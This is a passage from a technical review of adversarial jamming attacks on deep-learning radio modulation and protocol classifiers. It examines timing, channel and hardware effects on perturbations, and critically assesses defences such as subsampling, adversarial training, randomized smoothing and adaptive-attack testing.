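The weights w₁ and w₂ set the priority of each receiver. Combining the gradients worked better at every power level than computing two perturbations separately and adding them. Equal weights worked best when both channels had the same distribution. When the second channel's fading had twice the variance, the best weights were two thirds for the first and one third for the second. The attacker knew both networks, both signals and both channels, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who knows only one of the receivers.

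### Two kinds of timing error

A jammer faces two separate timing problems. Its perturbation may arrive earlier or later than the samples it was computed for. The defender may also start its window at a different point than the attacker assumed, so the perturbation lines up with the intended samples, but both are shifted within the network's input.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of timing errors by shifting FGSM perturbations relative to the signal. On the protocol data, a shift of a single sample already weakened the attack considerably. The damage kept falling until the shift reached about 100 samples, then levelled off above the damage from AWGN with the same energy. On RML2016.10a, the decline ended at about ten samples. At larger shifts, a weak attack with ε = 0.001 did no better than random noise, while stronger attacks lost less of their effect.

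A shift does so much harm because it pairs each component of the perturbation with the wrong slope, so the signs may match no better than random ones would. At 20 million samples a second, one sample lasts 50 nanoseconds. A radio wave travels 15 metres in that time, so an attacker who misjudges the difference between two path lengths by 15 metres is off by one sample. Processing delay is likely to be a larger problem, since a delay of only 5 microseconds shifts the perturbation by 100 samples.

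Flowers and colleagues tested the second problem in a simulation where the transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal, so the two stay aligned and only the start of the classifier's window moves. At an SPR of 12 dB, moving the window by four samples raised the classifier's accuracy by about 20 points. Offsets of more than eight samples did not weaken the attack significantly further.

One symbol in those signals is eight samples long, which may also explain why the Arizona group's modulation results level off near ten. A network can learn where symbols begin and end within its window, and a perturbation that exploits those positions stops working when they move. In an example that Flowers and his co-authors examined, the perturbed signal differed most from the original around the symbol locations.

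The jammer's radio may also be tuned slightly differently from the defender's. Flowers and colleagues trained a classifier on signals with frequency errors of up to 1% of the sampling rate. Errors in that range had little effect on its accuracy without an attack, but under attack even a 0.1% error raised its accuracy by about 10 points. An error of that size makes the phase drift by 0.36° per sample, or 46° over a window of 128 samples.

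In this test the signal and the perturbation drifted together. A separate jammer has its own oscillator, so its perturbation would drift relative to the signal. At 20 million samples a second, a frequency error of 0.1% of the sample rate is 20 kHz, which is only four millionths of a 5 GHz carrier frequency. Over a 512-sample window, that error would shift the perturbation's phase by about half a cycle, so a perturbation that started in the right phase would end in the opposite one.

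### Interrupted perturbations and channel noise

An attacker may transmit only part of the time to avoid detection, or miss the start of a window because it is still listening. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the perturbation while keeping the rest aligned with the signal. The attack on the protocol classifier remained effective when fewer than 50 of the 512 samples were missing, and with 300 missing it still did more damage than AWGN. On RML2016.10a, once more than ten samples were missing, the effect fell almost in proportion to the number missing.

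Missing samples harm the attack less than misplaced ones, because a missing sample adds nothing to the classifier's loss, while a misplaced one can have the wrong sign and lower it. If the loss is equally sensitive to every sample, an FGSM perturbation missing 50 of its 512 samples still achieves 90% of the full increase in loss, and one missing 300 achieves 41%. A complete perturbation that arrives one sample late may achieve less than 41%.

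The group also tested additive white Gaussian noise (AWGN) in the attacker's channel. Unlike the fading that Kim and his co-authors simulated, AWGN adds random values to the perturbation without weakening it or changing its phase. When the noise was as strong as the legitimate signal and the perturbation was 5 dB weaker than the noise, the protocol and modulation classifiers were each about 20% accurate. Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as still significant at such low perturbation-to-noise ratios.

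The perturbation in that example, however, had an SPR of 5 dB. This gave it almost a third of the signal's power, well above the group's own limit for a hidden perturbation. The noise also caused some of the loss in accuracy, since noise of that strength alone reduced the protocol classifier to about 70%. When the noise and the perturbation were each 10 dB below the signal, the modulation classifier kept about 40% accuracy. Zhang and his co-authors compare this with a published variant of FGSM that adapts ε during the calculation and left 0% at the same power ratios.

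They conclude that an attack computed without any channel information still works over a wide range of conditions. This holds for AWGN channels, so it doesn't contradict the near-total failure in the fading simulation. They expect unadjusted attacks to weaken in a fading channel and to recover when the attacker is close to the defender.

### From direct access to a simulated transmission

Flowers and colleagues compared the two situations using the same classifier design, a version of VT-CNN2 with longer filters. In the direct-access tests on RML2016.10a, they added FGSM perturbations to the classifier's input without further noise. FGSM did more damage than Gaussian noise even at an SPR of 30 dB, where the perturbation has a thousandth of the signal's power. At 10 dB, accuracy fell below the 9% expected from guessing among eleven modulations. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power to do the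 same damage.

Longer windows made the classifier more accurate but also more vulnerable. Flowers and his co-authors trained three networks that differed only in window length, which was 128, 256 or 512 samples. The longest window gave the highest accuracy at very high SPR. Below an SPR of 15 dB the order reversed, and the network with the shortest window did best. This agrees with the first-order formula, in which the gain grows with the number of inputs, but a real jammer would also have to stay aligned over more samples when the window is longer.

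The group's "over-the-air" tests were simulations in GNU Radio, with no radio transmission. The simulated channel added noise and, in some tests, a frequency error, but no fading. The perturbation came from the legitimate transmitter itself, which wanted to hide its modulation from an eavesdropper, so the attacker knew the signal perfectly, and the signal and perturbation passed through the same channel. A separate jammer would have neither advantage, so these results are better read as an upper range for what it could achieve.

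Noise helped the eavesdropper by weakening the attack for three of the four modulations the group tested. For one BPSK signal with an SPR of 10 dB, noise at an SNR of 17 dB was enough to restore the correct label in at least a quarter of the trials. When the noise had half the perturbation's power, the classifier favoured the correct label on average. In the larger tests, with an SPR of 8 dB, an eavesdropper with a high SNR misclassified BPSK nearly every time, but one with an SNR of 10 dB still recognised it 20% of the time.

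The reason may be that FGSM moves the signal just far enough into a region with the wrong label, and random noise moves some of the signals back out, because the perturbation is computed for the exact input and doesn't allow for noise. The transmitter had to raise the perturbation's power to an SPR of 4 dB to bring accuracy for BPSK close to zero across noise levels.

At that strength the perturbation also affects the intended receiver. The BPSK transmitter would need about 4 dB more SNR to keep the same bit error rate. With 16-QAM, whose symbols lie closer together, an SPR of 4 dB caused errors in about 16% of the bits even without noise. These errors wouldn't matter to a jammer who doesn't care about the message, but they might reveal the interference.

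Hardware would add further losses that the simulation leaves out. Flowers and colleagues mention filters that reject energy outside the signal's band, amplifiers that distort the waveform, and converters that round each sample to a limited number of levels. FGSM is particularly vulnerable to filtering because its components can jump between +ε and −ε from one sample to the next, which spreads the waveform's energy over a wide range of frequencies.

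### How much stored samples overstate the threat

The tests don't support using a single correction factor to estimate the damage a transmitter could do from a white-box result on stored samples. The attack keeps much of its effect over an AWGN channel with perfect timing, but with unknown fading it may keep almost none at low power, even if the attacker has the defender's exact weights. White-box results also overstate the damage more for weak perturbations than for strong ones, as the shifted attacks on RML2016.10a show. This matters because weak perturbations distinguish adversarial jamming from ordinary jamming.

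A separate jammer that computes a new FGSM perturbation for each window would probably do far less damage than the stored-sample figure suggests, because it would have to predict the samples, know its path to within about a centimetre and respond within nanoseconds. An attacker can avoid most of these demands by using universal perturbations trained on random phases, so the white-box accuracy under such perturbations is a better guide to the practical threat. The simulations by Bahramali and his co-authors come closest to this, though their channel applies only a phase rotation and noise.

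Radio measurements by Restuccia and colleagues support the view that the channel matters, but they concern imitation rather than jamming. Replayed recordings mostly failed, while FIRNet succeeded with feedback from the classifier. An attacker with such feedback doesn't need to know the channel, because every response already reflects the channel's effect.

The same group, Restuccia and his co-authors, proposed a way for a white-box jammer to operate without feedback. The jammer uses a single waveform computed to work on average over a set of signals and channel conditions. It repeats a sequence shorter than the classifier's window, so it can cover most of a packet without matching the window's length. The group tested its white-box attacks, including this one, on recordings from 1,000 Wi-Fi and aircraft transmitters and on a dataset of 24 modulations. Under several channel conditions, accuracy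 fell to as little as a third of its original value. These tests used datasets rather than a live jammer, as did the 2025 fingerprinting experiments of Ma and his co-authors.

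## Defences and the attacker knowledge they are tested against

A defender can try to keep the attacker ignorant of the classifier, or build a robust classifier that works even when the attacker knows everything about it. Secrecy helps to the extent that an attack does less damage when the attacker lacks some piece of knowledge. To show robustness, a defender has to measure the classifier's accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge. Researchers often claim that a radio defence is robust but support the claim with evidence that secrecy helps.

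### Secrecy as a defence

Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a key, and cryptographers usually follow this rule. Designs leak through staff, captured equipment and publications, and a defender rarely learns that a leak has happened. Replacing a key takes moments rather than the years a new design can take. Keeping a design secret also keeps outsiders from finding its weaknesses before an attacker does.

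The Arizona group's A1 tests with FGSM showed that a network's weights make a poor secret key, even though the defender can change all of them by retraining from a new random start. The training data are no easier to protect. Zhang and colleagues mention a proposal to encrypt the weights, parameters and training data, but doubt that such methods suit broadcast signals, which anyone in range can record.

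Imperfect secrecy can still be useful. An attacker who guessed the network type wrong needed five to six times the power of a white-box attacker, and extra power makes interference easier to detect. A transmitter's deliberate errors can also make its behaviour less useful to an attacker as training data. The defender can count on these advantages only while the attacker remains ignorant.

### A secret that the defender can change

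The choice of samples that the classifier uses is a better candidate for a key. *Gradient-based Adversarial Deep Modulation Classification with Data-driven Subsampling* (Yi and El Gamal, 2021) studied classifiers that save computation by keeping only 64, 32 or 16 samples from each 128-sample window. It used RML2016.10b, a dataset related to RML2016.10a, with ten modulations and 1.2 million windows.

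The comparison covered five ways of choosing the samples. Three each use a trained network to rank the samples by their contribution to the classification, and a fourth, called Holistic, picks the best from those three selections. The fifth, uniform subsampling, takes samples at regular intervals.

The attacker used the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) method, which searches for a perturbation that changes the label with as little energy as possible. Yi and El Gamal limited the perturbation's power to that of the noise. They call the attack white-box if the attacker knows the subsampling scheme and black-box if not. In both cases, the attacker knows the classifier's design and training data but computes the perturbation on a separately trained network. Both are therefore limited-knowledge attacks, and the "white-box" one is close to A1.

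These are the accuracies with uniform subsampling:

| Samples kept | No attack | Scheme unknown | Scheme known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 59.3% | 52.1% | 34.9% |
| 32 | 52.3% | 49.3% | 35.0% |
| 16 | 45.2% | 44.0% | 29.2% |

An attacker who assumes the wrong scheme keeps only 30% of the damage when the defender keeps 64 samples, 17% with 32 and 8% with 16. One likely reason is that the perturbation puts power into samples the defender discards. Two unrelated selections of 64 samples from 128 would share half of their positions on average, while two selections of 16 would share only an eighth.

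This knowledge changes the best strategy for both sides. Uniform subsampling gave the defender the highest accuracy when the attacker assumed a different scheme. For an attacker who has to guess, Yi and El Gamal recommend assuming Holistic when there are 64 or 32 samples and one of the network-based schemes when there are 16. They call the uniform assumption the least effective, although assuming Holistic was slightly less effective with 16 samples. But their averages for the attacker leave out correct guesses. An attacker who expects the defender to choose the best scheme should assume uniform subsampling, and if that guess is correct, accuracy with 64 samples drops from 52.1% to 34.9%.

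The defender can respond by switching schemes occasionally, as Yi and El Gamal recommend. If the defender picked one of the five at random each time and the attacker guessed at random, accuracy under attack would average about 44% by their figures for 64 samples. It is 34.9% for a defender who always uses uniform subsampling against an attacker who knows this. Without an attack, switching would lower accuracy by about two points. The defence satisfies Kerckhoffs's rule because the attacker could know all five schemes and still not know which one is in use. A stronger attacker would compute one perturbation against all five schemes at once, but the experiment doesn't include that attack.

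### Adversarial training

Adversarial training aims at robustness. The defender adds perturbed signals with their correct labels to the training set, so that the network learns to classify both versions. Zhang and colleagues write the new loss as

L̃ = γ L(x, y; θ) + (1 − γ) L(x + η, y; θ)

Here γ sets the weight of the unperturbed signals. Suppose the network gives the correct type a score of 0.9 on the original signal and 0.1 on the perturbed one. The losses are 0.11 and 2.30, and at γ = 0.5 the combined loss is 1.20. Nearly all of it comes from the perturbed signal, so training mainly corrects the network's error on that signal.

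The defender also has to decide which network to compute η on. In the version that Mądry and his co-authors developed, training looks for the weights θ with the lowest

average over signals of max over η in S of L(x + η, y; θ)

The maximum depends on θ, so the defender recomputes the perturbations as the network changes. The Arizona group instead trains an ordinary network, computes the perturbations on it, and then retrains it on the original and perturbed signals. This takes less computation, but none of the perturbations are computed from the retrained network's own gradients.

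The strength of the training perturbations also affects how well adversarial training works. Krunz and colleagues trained VT-CNN2 with FGSM perturbations at ε = 0.005 and tested it at several budgets. Accuracy improved under attacks at 0.001, 0.0025 and 0.005. They explain that training on strong FGSM examples also helps the network handle weaker ones, because the perturbations point in the same direction. Against the weakest perturbations, however, accuracy was lower than without adversarial training. They suggest that the perturbed examples may have blurred the relation between signals and labels. Accuracy was highest when the training budget matched the attacker's, which a defender wouldn't normally know.

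### The two-step defence

Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the budget first. An LSTM network assigns each window an ε of 0, 0.001, 0.003 or 0.005, and the receiver passes the window to a classifier trained for that value. In the main comparison γ is zero, so each classifier is specialised for one perturbation strength.

The estimator is correct 72% of the time and within one step of the correct answer 96.75% of the time. It makes the most mistakes when the perturbation is absent or small, where mistakes are hardest to avoid. It mistakes 31% of unperturbed windows for attacked ones and 24% of windows at ε = 0.001 for unperturbed ones, but recognises 82% of windows at ε = 0.005.

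At ε = 0.005, the original VT-CNN2 has about 10% accuracy and the two-step defence about 60%. The reported gain of up to 50% is this difference in percentage points. Without an attack, the defence reaches about 76% at high SNR and is less accurate than the original network, especially at SNRs between −10 and 10 dB.

That gain is over a network with no defence. The same paper's introduction describes gains of 30–50% over conventional adversarial training, which is a harder baseline to beat, but the figures of 10% and 60% don't support that claim. The perturbation was also far too strong to count as hidden, since ε = 0.005 gives an SPR of about 2 dB on these data and the group's own standard is 10 dB. Of the three attack strengths, only ε = 0.001 meets that standard.

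The group also compared its two-step defence with two others. A denoising autoencoder, which compresses each window into 64 numbers and reconstructs it before classification, reached about 50% accuracy at ε = 0.001 and high SNR but fell to near 10% as ε grew. An ensemble averaged the outputs of six networks, three working on I/Q samples and three on their Fourier transform. At ε = 0.001, the ensemble was less accurate than the two-step defence at high SNR (nearly 50% against over 60%) but more accurate at SNRs between −10 and 5 dB.

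### Which network the attacker knew

Krunz and colleagues state that the attacker has every parameter of the network as it was before adversarial training, but no access to the retrained network. They compare this with the white-box assumption. The attack is white-box against the original classifier, but limited-knowledge against the defence, because the attacker's copy is out of date.

Zhang and colleagues describe the same order of events in their 2024 account. The defender trains a first network on unperturbed data, the attacker steals it with all its weights, and the defender then retrains. They describe no attack computed on the retrained classifiers or on the estimator, yet they claim in the abstract that the gain holds when the attacker has "perfect knowledge of the defender".

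For example, the earlier four-input network has gradient (0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and FGSM at ε = 0.1 raises its loss by 0.10. If retraining changes the gradient to (0.3, 0.3, −0.2, 0.2), the old perturbation, (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), contributes 0.03, −0.03, −0.02 and 0.02. These sum to zero, so the defence appears perfect. But FGSM on the retrained network again raises the loss by 0.10, so retraining has changed which perturbation works without making the network less vulnerable to FGSM.

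The A1 experiments are a rough control, because in them the defender retrains from a new random start with no defence. With FGSM at ε = 0.001, A1 was almost as damaging to VT-CNN2 as the white-box attack. Retraining alone gives little protection against old FGSM perturbations, so the two-step defence's gain against them probably comes from adversarial training.

With DeepFool, however, a new random start alone raised VT-CNN2's accuracy by 26 points in the A1 test at an SNR of 16 dB. The two-step defence reached 57% accuracy at high SNR after training on DeepFool perturbations. If the attacker computed the test perturbations on the old network, retraining of any kind could have produced most of that improvement.

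Another DeepFool result doesn't fit this pattern. When the defender trained with FGSM perturbations and the attacker used DeepFool, accuracy was only 8 points above the original network's, compared with 26 points from retraining alone. Perhaps the estimator, trained on FGSM, sent many windows to the wrong classifier. The group may also have computed these perturbations on a different network from the one its general description implies. In either case, the defence works much better when the defender has guessed the attacker's method.

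### Randomized smoothing

A certified defence replaces such tests with a proof that no perturbation below a stated limit can change the label. In randomized smoothing, the most widely used certified defence, the defender makes many copies of the received window, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, classifies all the copies and outputs the most frequent label.

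Adding a small perturbation to the window only shifts the centre of this cloud of noisy copies. If the cloud is wide compared with the shift, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and most copies keep their label. Let p₁ be the probability of the most frequent label and p₂ that of the runner-up. The standard result is that the output can't change under any perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

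where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, R is 2.33σ.

The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the weights and σ but not the noise values, however the attacker computes the perturbation. It applies to the perturbation as the defender receives it, so the attacker's knowledge of the channel and timing makes no difference. But it only ensures that the label stays the same, even if that label was already wrong without the perturbation.

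Zhang and colleagues see the main obstacle for radio as the lack of an obvious way for a defender to bound the perturbation it will receive. An altered image must still look right to a person, which limits the perturbation, but a jammer can move closer or turn up its power. One answer is to use a detection threshold as the bound. If the defender can detect any perturbation above an SPR of 10 dB, smoothing only has to cover the weaker ones.

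A modulation window has 256 numbers, so the added noise has a total energy of about 256σ². The guarantee covers perturbations up to a length of 2.33σ, which have an energy of up to 5.4σ², about 1/47 of the noise energy. If the defender adds noise 10 dB below the signal, the guarantee holds down to an SPR of about 27 dB. Extending it to 10 dB would require noise with almost five times the signal's power, and few classifiers would give one label 99% of the time in such noise. For a protocol window with 1,024 numbers, the noise would need 19 times the signal's power.

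A second difficulty is the time that certification takes. To be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.99, the defender must classify 688 noisy copies and get the same label for all of them. A receiver that has to act immediately could hardly do that for every 26-microsecond protocol window, but it could use fewer copies to get a more stable label without a certificate.

Other certified defences limit how quickly the network's outputs can change as its input changes. If the gap between the top two outputs is m and can't shrink by more than K per unit of perturbation length, no perturbation shorter than m/K can change the label. These methods avoid the repeated noise, but the defender still has to choose the limit.

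### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training remains the usual baseline for new defences, most of which try to cope with attacks that the defender did not train against.

*Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues, 2025) uses meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks. Each task pairs one of five attack methods with one of eleven substitute classifiers. An inner loop adapts the weights to one task for a few steps. An outer loop then changes the starting weights so that this adaptation works better. The receiver later adapts to new surroundings with unlabelled signals and five or ten labelled ones per modulation.

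The defence was trained on RML2016.10a and tested on RML2018.01A, a newer dataset with longer windows and harder channels, using seven modulations common to both. After adaptation with ten labelled signals per modulation, the error rate under attack was 39.1%, compared with 52.0% for ordinary adversarial training followed by the same adaptation. The test used five of the 55 combinations of attack method and substitute, which the paper describes as completely unseen. However, the training set still included every method, because each one occurs with eleven substitutes and only five combinations were left out.

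In *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025), Dong, Wang and colleagues remove the signal samples that most harm classification. A detector checks each window for an attack and, if it finds none, passes the window to the original classifier. For attacked signals, the defence estimates Shapley values, which measure how much each sample raises or lowers the score of the correct type, averaged over combinations of the other samples. It deletes the positions with the most negative values and retrains the classifier on the shortened windows. Finding those positions requires labelled signals that have undergone the same attack. The main tests used 330 such signals. With only 40, accuracy at ε = 0.1 was about 9% lower.

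The deleted positions are the same for every window, so this defence is also a form of subsampling. Yi and El Gamal's results suggest that much of its benefit could depend on the attacker not knowing which positions remain, because an attacker who knew could put all its power into those.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, clean the signal before classifying it. They train a transformer on mixtures of an unperturbed signal x and random noise ν,

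xₜ = t x + (1 − t) ν

where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the unperturbed signal. The network learns to predict x from any mixture, without seeing a single attack. In use, it treats the received window as such a mixture, with a fixed t that the defender chooses in advance.

A low t removes more of the perturbation but also damages the signal. Stronger attacks require a lower t, so the defender benefits from knowing the attack's strength, as in the two-step defence. The denoiser did consistently worse against MIM, the momentum method, than against BIM and PGD at the same strength.

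| Defence | What the attacker knew | Attack adapted to the defence? | Result under attack | Result without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-learning (Owfi and colleagues) | Training data from the new surroundings, but not the defender's network | No; computed on undefended substitutes | 60.9% accuracy with ten labelled signals per modulation | Not reported |
| Removal of harmful samples (Dong and colleagues) | Apparently the original classifier, before retraining | No adapted attack described | Accuracy up by about 25% (FGSM), 51% (BIM) and 34% (PGD) over no defence, at ε = 0.1 | Detector sends about 97% of windows to the original classifier |
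| Denoising (Liu and colleagues) | The classifier, in the paper's definition of an attack | The definition leaves out the denoiser | At least 20.58% better than adversarial training under PGD, in relative terms | 10.20% better than adversarial training, in relative terms |

The three defences can't be ranked from these results because they were tested on different signals, with different numbers of modulations and attack strengths. A relative gain of 20.58% is also hard to compare with other results, since it could mean a rise from 50% to about 60% or from 10% to about 12%. Dong and colleagues tested only signals with an SNR above 7 dB, and Liu and colleagues only signals at 10 dB. The perturbation budgets aren't comparable either. Dong and colleagues' ε = 0.1 would be more than ten times the signal's amplitude on the original scale of RML2016.10a, so they must have rescaled the data.

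### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs against the complete defence, including any detector, filter or retrained network. It applies the white-box argument to the system that will actually run. The details differ from one defence to another:

- After adversarial training, the tester computes the perturbation on the final weights. If the receiver keeps adapting, as in the meta-learning defence, these are the weights after adaptation.
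- With a denoiser, the tester follows the gradient back through the classifier and then the denoiser. Liu and colleagues use a single pass of an ordinary transformer, so this gradient is straightforward to compute.
- With a detector, the tester looks for a perturbation that misleads the classifier and also keeps the detector's score below its threshold. In the defence by Dong and colleagues, a perturbation that escapes detection reaches the original, unprotected classifier.

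The two-step defence needs slightly more care, because its choice between classifiers is abrupt and gives no useful gradient. A tester can replace the choice with a weighted average. If s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the estimator's scores for the four budgets and p₀ to p₃ are the scores that the matching classifiers give to the correct type, the attack can maximise

−log (s₀p₀ + s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃)

This loss rises when a classifier makes a mistake and when the estimator gives more weight to a classifier that handles the signal badly. The tester then checks the resulting perturbation on the real system, which switches abruptly between classifiers. Masked gradients can make this attack fail too, so transferred perturbations and random search remain useful checks.

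A test that uses only transferred perturbations can make a defence look stronger than it is, because the result also depends on the substitute. In image experiments by Awad and his co-authors, robustly trained targets withstood perturbations from ordinary substitutes much better than perturbations from robustly trained substitutes. The radio defences that use retrained networks are mostly tested against perturbations from ordinary networks, which is the easier test.

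The radio results would be much easier to interpret if the experiments included a control network that the defender retrains from a new random start with no defence. Readers could then subtract the benefit of merely having different weights. It would also help to attack each version of the classifier at the same power, using gradients from that version, and to count a signal as safe only if every attack tried on it fails.
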